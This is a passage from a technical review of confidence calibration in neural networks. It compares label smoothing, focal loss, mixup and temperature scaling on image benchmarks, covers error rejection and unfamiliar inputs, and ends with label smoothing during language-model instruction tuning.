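Part of the problem seems to be that a single temperature can't correct these networks at every confidence level. On CIFAR-10, the smoothed network remained overconfident in its less confident answers even after scaling. Wang, Feng and Zhang also tried histogram binning, which can correct different errors at different confidence levels because it groups answers by confidence and replaces each group's confidence with its accuracy on held-out data. With binning, ordinary training still had the lowest ECE on all four data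 sets, but its lead over label smoothing shrank to 0.2 points or less on three of them. The lost distinction probably does more harm when the aim is to reject likely errors, since that depends on ranking answers by confidence.

If lowering confidence makes a network less calibratable, raising it might do the opposite. Wang, Feng and Zhang tested this with an inverse focal loss:

inverse focal loss = −(1 + p)^γ log p

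Here p is again the probability of the correct class. With γ = 2, the factor in front of the cross-entropy is 1.21 at p = 0.1 and 3.61 at p = 0.9, so easy examples get more weight. As intended, the raw outputs were more overconfident than with cross-entropy in most cases. After temperature scaling, the ECE was lower than with cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. But cross-entropy did well on SVHN, ordinary focal loss with γ = 1 was best on 20 Newsgroups, and there was no clear trend with histogram binning. The experiment shows that a network that is more overconfident before temperature scaling can be better calibrated after it, but not that inverse focal loss is generally a better choice.

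### Why the results on focal loss disagree

Mukhoti and colleagues found that focal loss improves calibration after scaling, while Wang, Feng and Zhang found that focal loss makes it worse. Differences between their networks can't fully explain the disagreement, because Wang, Feng and Zhang report similar results for a 110-layer ResNet, which Mukhoti and colleagues also used. Focal loss had only a small advantage on that network in Mukhoti and colleagues' results (4.12 against 4.43 on CIFAR-100 and 1.07 against 1.09 on CIFAR-10).

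The strength of the loss probably matters more. Wang, Feng and Zhang tried γ = 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 and kept the value with the lowest raw ECE on the test data. Choosing γ on the test data makes focal loss look better than it should in the raw comparison. Choosing it by raw ECE may also put focal loss at a disadvantage after scaling, because the γ that best offsets overconfidence may not produce the network that temperature scaling can calibrate best.

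With these settings, focal loss also lowered accuracy, from 90.5% to 87.8% on CIFAR-10, from 64.6% to 60.4% on CIFAR-100, and from 72.9% to 59.2% on 20 Newsgroups. In Mukhoti and colleagues' experiments, FLSD-53 never lowered accuracy by more than 1.3 percentage points. A network that loses 14 points of accuracy is badly trained, and its calibration is weak evidence about focal loss with sensible settings.

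The two studies disagree less on CIFAR-10 than they seem to. Both tried focal loss with a fixed γ of 3, and in Mukhoti and colleagues' results this setting beat temperature-scaled cross-entropy with two networks and did worse with the other two. The clear gains came on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. A fair test would choose the γ that gives the lowest ECE on held-out data after scaling, and neither study did this.

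A fixed strength is also hard to reuse on new data. Wang, Feng and Zhang varied the size of the CIFAR-10 training set and found that the best strength of both label smoothing and focal loss fell as the set grew and accuracy rose. Temperature scaling, by contrast, gave a low ECE even with little held-out data.

*h-calibration* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) still describes the effectiveness of training-time remedies as controversial. It adds that these remedies reduce accuracy and require retraining, which is expensive for a model already in use. The objection about accuracy holds for strong focal loss, but it is too general because mixup often raises accuracy.

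### Mixup after temperature scaling

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *On the Pitfall of Mixup for Uncertainty Calibration*, made the same kind of comparison for mixup. They trained four ResNets, with 18 to 152 layers, on SVHN, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, and compared mixup at α = 0.1, 0.5 and 1 with ordinary training, for a total of 48 comparisons. Before temperature scaling, mixup had the lower ECE in 29 (60%). After temperature scaling, its ECE was lower in 7, tied in 2 and higher in 39 (81%).

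Six of the seven wins came on CIFAR-100. Mixup with α = 0.1 gave all four networks a lower scaled ECE there (1.4 to 1.9) than ordinary training did (2.4 to 2.6). Weak mixup can therefore improve calibration even after scaling, but the same α worsened the scaled ECE of every network on SVHN and CIFAR-10, by up to half a point. Stronger mixing gave the best accuracy on CIFAR-100, on average 3.6 to 3.8 percentage points above ordinary training, but almost no calibration advantage.

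To find the cause, Wang, Li and colleagues tested variants of mixup that each kept only part of the method. One variant blended only the labels, and another shrank images and labels towards their averages without the random part of mixup. Both had a higher scaled ECE than ordinary training on all four data sets, by 0.6 to 2.2 points on average. Two other variants kept hard labels. One blended only images of the same class, and the other blended any images but left the label unchanged. Both had a lower scaled ECE than ordinary training on every data set except Tiny-ImageNet, but they lost much of mixup's accuracy.

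This is compatible with the finding by Thulasidasan and colleagues that blending images alone brought little benefit, because they looked at raw outputs, where soft labels help by lowering confidence. When temperature scaling lowers confidence after training instead, the soft labels mainly do harm.

*Beyond One-Hot Labels* instead attributes plain mixup's failure to improve calibration to its images, arguing that overlaid photographs look too unlike real ones for what the network learns from them to carry over. The hard-label variants are evidence against this explanation, because their images are blended too.

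Wang, Li and colleagues then devised a repair that keeps the blended images but trains on hard labels. It blends the same two images twice, in different proportions, and runs both blends through the network. If the network's outputs mix in the same proportions as the images, two equations are enough to recover the output for each original. With shares of 0.8 and 0.2 for image A, for example,

output for A = (0.8 × output for blend 1 − 0.2 × output for blend 2) / 0.6

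Training compares this recovered output with A's hard label, and does the same for B. The best version repeats the step in several layers and keeps the two proportions at least 0.5 apart. It had higher average accuracy and lower scaled ECE than ordinary training on all four data sets. The reduction in ECE was 0.5 points on CIFAR-100 and about 0.1 or less elsewhere, so the method mostly removes mixup's harm to scaled ECE and improves little on ordinary training.

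*Tailoring Mixup to Data for Calibration* (Bouniot, Mozharovskyi and d'Alché-Buc, 2023) repeated the comparison with a 101-layer ResNet. After scaling, mixup was again worse than ordinary training on all three data sets: 1.47 against 0.58 on CIFAR-10, 2.58 against 1.82 on CIFAR-100, and 1.93 against 1.62 on Tiny-ImageNet. A version of the repair was worse than ordinary training on both CIFAR sets and slightly better on Tiny-ImageNet.

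Their own method mixes similar images strongly but keeps mixtures of dissimilar images close to one of the originals, because a blend of very different images often resembles neither class. After temperature scaling, it had a lower ECE than ordinary training on all three data sets, at 0.47, 1.11 and 1.06. This is the most promising result for mixup here, though it comes from the method's inventors.

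Combining remedies can also reduce confidence too much. Wang, Li and colleagues report that Wen and colleagues found in 2020 that mixup combined with an ensemble, which averages the predictions of several networks, was worse calibrated than either method alone, because both lower confidence.

### Noisy labels

In Chidambaram and Ge's experiments with switched labels, mixup had much lower ECE and cross-entropy than ordinary training plus temperature scaling. With half the labels switched, ordinary training plus temperature scaling had an ECE of 55.4 on CIFAR-10, against 17.6 for mixup alone. The figures were 58.5 against 6.5 on CIFAR-100, and 48.0 against 13.1 on SVHN. Mixup also had a much lower ECE on both CIFAR sets without switched labels. Ordinary training had the lower ECE only on SVHN without switched labels, at 7.0 against 9.2.

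On CIFAR-100 with its original labels, ordinary training had an ECE of 43.7 after temperature scaling, compared with 1.3 for Guo and colleagues' ResNet. One reason is that Chidambaram and Ge left out weight decay and data augmentation (random changes to the training images) so that the networks would fit every training label, as their theorem assumes. The other is that temperature scaling barely lowered the ECE, which was 45.5 before scaling. As on CIFAR-10, the temperature was a poor fit, here even without noisy labels. The test cross-entropy after scaling was 5.50, worse than the 4.61 from giving all 100 classes equal probability. Chidambaram and Ge offer a different explanation, that the temperature needed for a low ECE would be too high to minimize cross-entropy.

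Their test on artificial data has the same weakness. It used two clouds of points that overlapped so much that no classifier could be right more than about 53% of the time. Ordinary training with temperature scaling had an ECE of 46.9, compared with 19.5 for mixup and 10.2 for a version of mixup that blends five points. With only two classes, a very high temperature brings every confidence close to 50%, so it would have left an ECE of a few points at most.

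## Error rejection, unfamiliar inputs and language models

A low ECE doesn't guarantee that a network's wrong answers have lower confidence than its right ones. This ranking matters when a system uses confidence to choose which cases to send to a person, as in the diagnostic system that passes uncertain cases to a doctor. Label smoothing, focal loss and mixup all tended to make the ranking worse on image benchmarks, even where they improved calibration.

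### Rejecting likely errors

In selective classification, a network answers only when its confidence is above a threshold. Its coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and its risk is the error rate among those answers. Raising the threshold lowers coverage, but it lowers risk only if the errors tend to have low confidence.

Suppose two networks give the same four answers with different confidences:

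| Answer | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 76% | 99% |
| Right | 74% | 98% |
| Right | 72% | 97% |
| Wrong | 78% | 90% |

Network 1 has an average confidence of 75% and an accuracy of 75%, so its ECE is zero if all four answers fall into one group. But its only wrong answer has the highest confidence, so any threshold that rejects it also rejects the three right answers. Network 2 is badly overconfident, with an ECE of 21 points, but a threshold of 95% rejects its wrong answer and keeps the three right ones.

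A common measure of this ranking is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random confidences give 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%. Network 1 scores 0% and network 2 scores 100%.

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, measured AUROC for all three remedies, using four networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and one on ImageNet. These are five of the nine comparisons:

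| Data and network | Ordinary | Label smoothing | Focal loss | Mixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 90.8 | 81.9 | 90.7 | 86.9 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 93.2 | 85.3 | 91.9 | 91.2 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 85.0 | 82.9 | 84.2 | 84.0 |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet | 87.8 | 86.8 | 86.9 | 87.5 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 85.9 | 85.1 | 84.8 | 85.7 |

Ordinary training had the highest AUROC in all nine cases. Label smoothing did the most harm on CIFAR-10, where it lowered AUROC by 6 to 9 points. Focal loss never lowered it by more than 1.4 points, and mixup lowered it by less than half a point on ImageNet and with three of the four networks on CIFAR-100.

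AUROC doesn't measure how many errors a network makes, and mixup often reduces that number. For three of the four networks tested on CIFAR-100, mixup had a lower average risk than ordinary training across all levels of coverage. A user who cares about the errors that get through might therefore still prefer mixup in those cases.

Temperature scaling doesn't improve the ranking either. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, found that a temperature fitted on held-out data lowered the AUROC of six ordinary networks by 0.2 to 1.8 points. Even the best temperature for the test images raised it by less than 0.3 points.

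Zhu and colleagues explain why better calibration does not always improve ranking by splitting the avoidable part of the cross-entropy into calibration loss and grouping loss. Calibration loss is the mismatch between confidence and accuracy at each level of confidence. Grouping loss arises when answers with the same confidence have different chances of being right. On CIFAR-10, label smoothing lowered the confidence of right answers so that more of them overlapped in confidence with wrong ones, which increased the grouping loss. This fits Wang, Feng and Zhang's finding that the remedies erase differences between easy and hard images.

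Changes to training can improve calibration without making a network worse at ranking errors. In *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration*, Horowitz and Gal (2026) added a penalty that encourages the network to make similar predictions for training examples with similar internal representations. Networks trained this way ranked errors better than ordinary networks did in all five image comparisons.

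### Why label smoothing harms rejection

In *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of label smoothing by changing only its strength between training runs. They trained a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer on ImageNet, and trained a third network to label every pixel of the street scenes in the Cityscapes data set.

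Smoothing slightly reduced the error rate when the networks rejected no inputs. As they rejected more inputs, the smoothed networks soon became worse than the ordinary ones, and stronger smoothing made them worse still. To keep errors within 1%, all the smoothed ImageNet networks had to reject almost every image. In one street scene, both the ordinary and the smoothed network mistook part of a pavement for road, but only the smoothed one was highly confident.

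Xia and colleagues explain this through the gradients of the loss. Let tₖ be the true probability of class k for some input, and pₖ the network's. The slope of cross-entropy with respect to the logit of class k is pₖ − tₖ. Label smoothing replaces tₖ with (1 − ε)tₖ + ε/K, which changes the slope by

ε tₖ − ε/K

Training moves each logit against its slope, so the first term lowers the logit, and by more when tₖ is larger. The second term raises all logits equally, which doesn't change the probabilities. For the class the network predicts, tₖ is the probability that the answer is right. With ε = 0.1, the downward push is 0.09 for an answer with a 90% chance of being right, but only 0.03 for one with a 30% chance. If the network starts equally confident in both answers, smoothing reduces its confidence more in the one that is more likely to be right.

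The ranking gets worse because a network fits some inputs better than others. If it fitted the smoothed labels perfectly, smoothing would not harm the ranking, because it keeps the true probabilities in the same order.

The argument concerns single training steps, so it doesn't prove how a finished network treats new images, but measurements on new images support it. Among answers with the same confidence, the ResNet-50 trained with label smoothing had a higher top logit for wrong answers than for right ones. With ordinary training, the top logits were about equal.

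Xia and colleagues then mixed 40,000 ImageNet photographs with 50,889 sketches of the same classes, which the networks should handle less well. They accepted the most confident 10% of answers. The network with ordinary training made 168 errors in 9,088 accepted answers. Smoothing with ε = 0.1 raised this to 470, and ε = 0.3 to 905. On the accepted sketches alone, the error rate was 6.4% with ordinary training, 17.8% with ε = 0.1 and 27.4% with ε = 0.3.

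The damage is largely reversible. Logit normalisation, which Cattelan and Silva had tested on many pretrained networks, replaces the confidence with the score

z_max / (Σₖ |zₖ|^r)^(1/r)

where z_max is the largest logit and one chooses r on held-out data. Suppose a network with two classes gives logits of 3 and 1 to one image, and 5 and 3 to another. The softmax depends only on the difference between them, so the confidence is 88% both times. With r = 2, however, the scores are 0.95 and 0.86. The image with the higher top logit gets the lower score, and in a smoothed network that image is more likely to be an error.

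Normalisation greatly improved rejection in the smoothed networks and made little difference to the ordinary ones, whose top logits lack this extra information. The score isn't a probability, so it can rank answers but can't replace a calibrated confidence. The score is useful mainly for networks that someone else has trained. Xia and colleagues note that label smoothing is so common on ImageNet that papers sometimes don't mention it, and that many pretrained networks with surprisingly poor rejection were trained with it.

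### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A classifier with ten classes assigns one of them to any input, even random noise. Its confidence on unfamiliar inputs should be low, so that a threshold can reject them. AUROC measures this too, as the probability that a random familiar input gets higher confidence than a random unfamiliar one.

Thulasidasan and colleagues trained a 16-layer network on STL-10, a small set of photographs in ten classes. They then showed it ImageNet pictures from other classes, and Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance as the training images:

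| Method | Other ImageNet classes | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 80.6 | 73.3 |
| Ordinary training, temperature scaling | 56.2 | 54.2 |
| Mixup (α = 0.4) | 83.3 | 95.9 |

Mixup helped a lot with noise but only a little with real pictures, which are the harder and more realistic test. Thulasidasan and colleagues attribute temperature scaling's poor result to lower confidence on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Lower confidence alone can't explain it, because AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences. Temperature scaling can change that order when there are more than two classes, but a fall of 19 to 24 points is unusual for an ordinary network.

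For focal loss, Mukhoti and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on SVHN's house numbers and on CIFAR-10 images with heavy added noise. *Dual Focal Loss for Calibration* (2023) reports the same tests for two more networks. The first two networks in each group below come from Mukhoti and colleagues:

| Unfamiliar inputs | Network | Ordinary | Label smoothing | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
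| SVHN | ResNet-110 | 61.7 | 68.7 | 90.8 |
| SVHN | Wide ResNet | 96.8 | 84.6 | 98.3 |
| SVHN | ResNet-50 | 94.3 | 78.9 | 92.5 |
| SVHN | DenseNet-121 | 84.4 | 78.8 | 89.6 |
| Noisy CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 77.5 | 72.2 | 85.1 |
| Noisy CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 81.1 | 71.1 | 87.1 |
| Noisy CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 86.2 | 72.0 | 89.5 |
| Noisy CIFAR-10 | DenseNet-121 | 87.6 | 73.7 | 89.5 |

Focal loss did better than ordinary training in seven of the eight tests, and label smoothing did worse in seven. The gains from focal loss were between 1 and 8 points, except for a 29-point gain for ResNet-110 on SVHN, which was due mostly to that network's very low score after ordinary training. Temperature scaling changed the scores of networks trained the ordinary way by less than 3 points in these tests.

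This evidence is thin because the mixup result rests on one network and one training set, as Thulasidasan and colleagues acknowledge, and the focal loss results rest on four networks, all trained on CIFAR-10. The noisy CIFAR-10 images are also a doubtful test. They still show the ten known classes, so a network that recognises a noisy horse with justified confidence gets a worse score.

Focal loss can help detect unfamiliar inputs and still harm error rejection, because the two tasks need low confidence on different inputs. Zhu and colleagues point out that misclassified inputs tend to lie between known classes, where two answers are plausible, while unfamiliar inputs may lie far from all known classes. In their experiments, several methods designed to detect unfamiliar inputs also made error rejection worse.

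### Staying calibrated when the data change

Often the classes stay the same but the images change, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner. The network should then keep classifying images, but its confidence should fall along with its accuracy.

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest test of this in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*. They trained 420 networks on eight tasks, including chest X-rays, mammograms, tissue samples and wildlife photographs. The test images came from different scanners, places or populations than the training images, or differed in other realistic ways. The comparison included label smoothing and focal loss but not mixup.

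Before any correction, the best training method combined label smoothing with entropy regularisation, which directly rewards spread-out predictions. It had the lowest ECE on the changed images in seven of the eight tasks, and in two tasks its ECE was half that of ordinary training. Label smoothing alone was less consistent. The combination often made calibration worse on familiar images. This is unsurprising because accuracy usually falls when the data change, so a network that is underconfident on familiar images may have about the right confidence on changed ones.

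After post-hoc calibration, no training method consistently beat ordinary cross-entropy. Adding unrelated pictures of textures to the held-out data, about one for every ten ordinary images, did help. Temperature scaling fitted on this mixture was among the best methods on changed images for every training loss, though it sometimes increased the error on familiar ones. Starting from a large pretrained model and averaging several networks also helped, but adding the texture images often made calibration worse for averaged networks. Roschewitz and colleagues conclude that special training losses are unnecessary when one can calibrate afterwards.

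The evidence of this kind is weaker for mixup. When Thulasidasan and colleagues added increasing noise to STL-10 images, the mixup network's confidence fell gradually, much as its accuracy did. The ordinary network's confidence first fell, then rose again as the images became unrecognisable. With temperature scaling, confidence dropped sharply even when the noise was too weak to hide what the image showed.

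On familiar data, the comparison by Horowitz and Gal also supports correction after training. Temperature scaling lowered the ECE of eight training methods on CIFAR from 2.2–6.3 points to 0.5–1.1. They also compared cross-entropy on test data, which reflects accuracy as well as calibration. After scaling, focal loss was slightly to moderately better than ordinary training on both CIFAR sets, but worse on Tiny-ImageNet and on three sets of tabular data. Label smoothing was worse than ordinary training on all the image sets, but clearly better on the 20 Newsgroups messages, with a cross-entropy of 0.64 against 0.73.

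### Language models

A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each prediction is a classification in which every token in the vocabulary is a class. After the initial training on large amounts of text, developers usually tune the model on examples of instructions and good responses. In this instruction tuning, every token of the response is a hard label, so the loss keeps falling as the model becomes more confident in that token, as in an image classifier.

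*Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* adds a second explanation of how fine-tuning could worsen calibration. Users' questions differ from the tuning examples, and a theorem by Oh and colleagues gives an upper limit on calibration error for such new data. The limit is higher when the model's internal features largely duplicate each other, and earlier studies found that fine-tuning makes features less varied. A higher limit allows worse calibration but doesn't prove that it occurs.

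The experiments covered three open models, each tuned on three instruction sets with and without label smoothing (ε = 0.1). These are the ECEs on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, without smoothing and then with it:

| Model | Alpaca | Tulu3Mixture | OpenHermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 13.4 → 9.4 | 9.6 → 2.8 | 7.1 → 1.4 |
| Llama3-8B | 11.3 → 7.3 | 5.0 → 1.2 | 3.8 → 1.6 |
| Gemma2-2B | 34.3 → 12.5 | 34.1 → 2.0 | 35.3 → 1.6 |

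Accuracy on MMLU changed by at most 1.1 points. ECE also fell on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text, and on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. One pair of HellaSwag results is identical for Mistral and Gemma2 to three decimal places, which looks like a copying error, but the overall pattern doesn't depend on it. A bigger limitation is that the comparison is with uncorrected models, so it doesn't show whether smoothing is better than temperature scaling after tuning.

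Among Llama 3 models tuned on the same data, label smoothing clearly helped the one with 8 billion parameters but had much less effect on those with 3 billion and 1 billion. The proposed reason is that a small model with a large vocabulary can't become very confident. To give one token a probability of 90% when all the others are equally likely, its logit must be 12.6 higher than theirs with a vocabulary of 32,000, and 14.7 higher with 256,000. The last layer computes the logits from D numbers, where D is the model's hidden size. If each of these numbers is bounded, the norm of the logit vector can grow only in proportion to √D. A small D therefore limits confidence, so label smoothing has little overconfidence to remove.

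Gemma2-2B doesn't fit this account. It is small and has a vocabulary of 256,000, yet it had the largest error and the largest improvement. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* attributes this to Gemma2's cap on its logits, which it says lets a small model become overconfident. But a cap makes large logits smaller, which by the same theorem should reduce confidence. The theorem may still explain the Llama results, but vocabulary and hidden size alone don't determine whether smoothing will help.

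Label smoothing also takes a lot of memory when the vocabulary is large, because its loss includes the logit of every token. A standard implementation needed 28,000 MB to compute this loss for Gemma2-2B on 8,192 tokens of text, while a purpose-built one needed 1,164 MB.

A 2026 follow-up, *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, tested whether the benefit carries over to languages that are rare or absent in the tuning data. On GlobalMMLU, a version of MMLU in 42 languages, tuning Llama-3.1-8B on OpenHermes raised its average ECE from 2.3 to 7.1 points, and smoothing reduced this to 3.2. For Gemma2-2B, the figures were 5.1, 31.7 and 4.4. In Yoruba, which the tuning data didn't include, ordinary tuning increased confidence without improving accuracy, and smoothing prevented much of the increase.

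The results were weaker on MMLU-ProX, a harder exam in 29 languages with up to ten options per question. Smoothing lowered the ECE of every tuned model, but Llama's fell only from 15.9 to 15.3 with OpenHermes and from 16.3 to 14.8 with Tulu3Mixture. Tuning doesn't always harm calibration. Mistral-7B's ECE on this exam fell from 15.0 to about 13 after tuning, even without smoothing.

Researchers have also tested focal loss and mixup on text, though with classifiers rather than models that write answers. Thulasidasan and colleagues blended the lists of numbers that represent words, because blending two sentences word by word would produce nonsense. This lowered the ECE of a small network on all three text collections they used. Horowitz and Gal trained a small classifier on top of RoBERTa, an older language model, to tell positive from negative Amazon reviews. Before temperature scaling, focal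 loss gave a worse test cross-entropy (0.30) than ordinary training (0.23) or label smoothing (0.22).

These results all concern the probabilities a model gives to tokens or answer options. A chatbot can also state its confidence in words, for example by writing that it is 90% sure. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* notes that researchers don't yet know how far such generated statements reflect a model's actual confidence. Better calibrated token probabilities therefore don't imply that the answers a chatbot says it is 90% sure of will be right 90% of the time.
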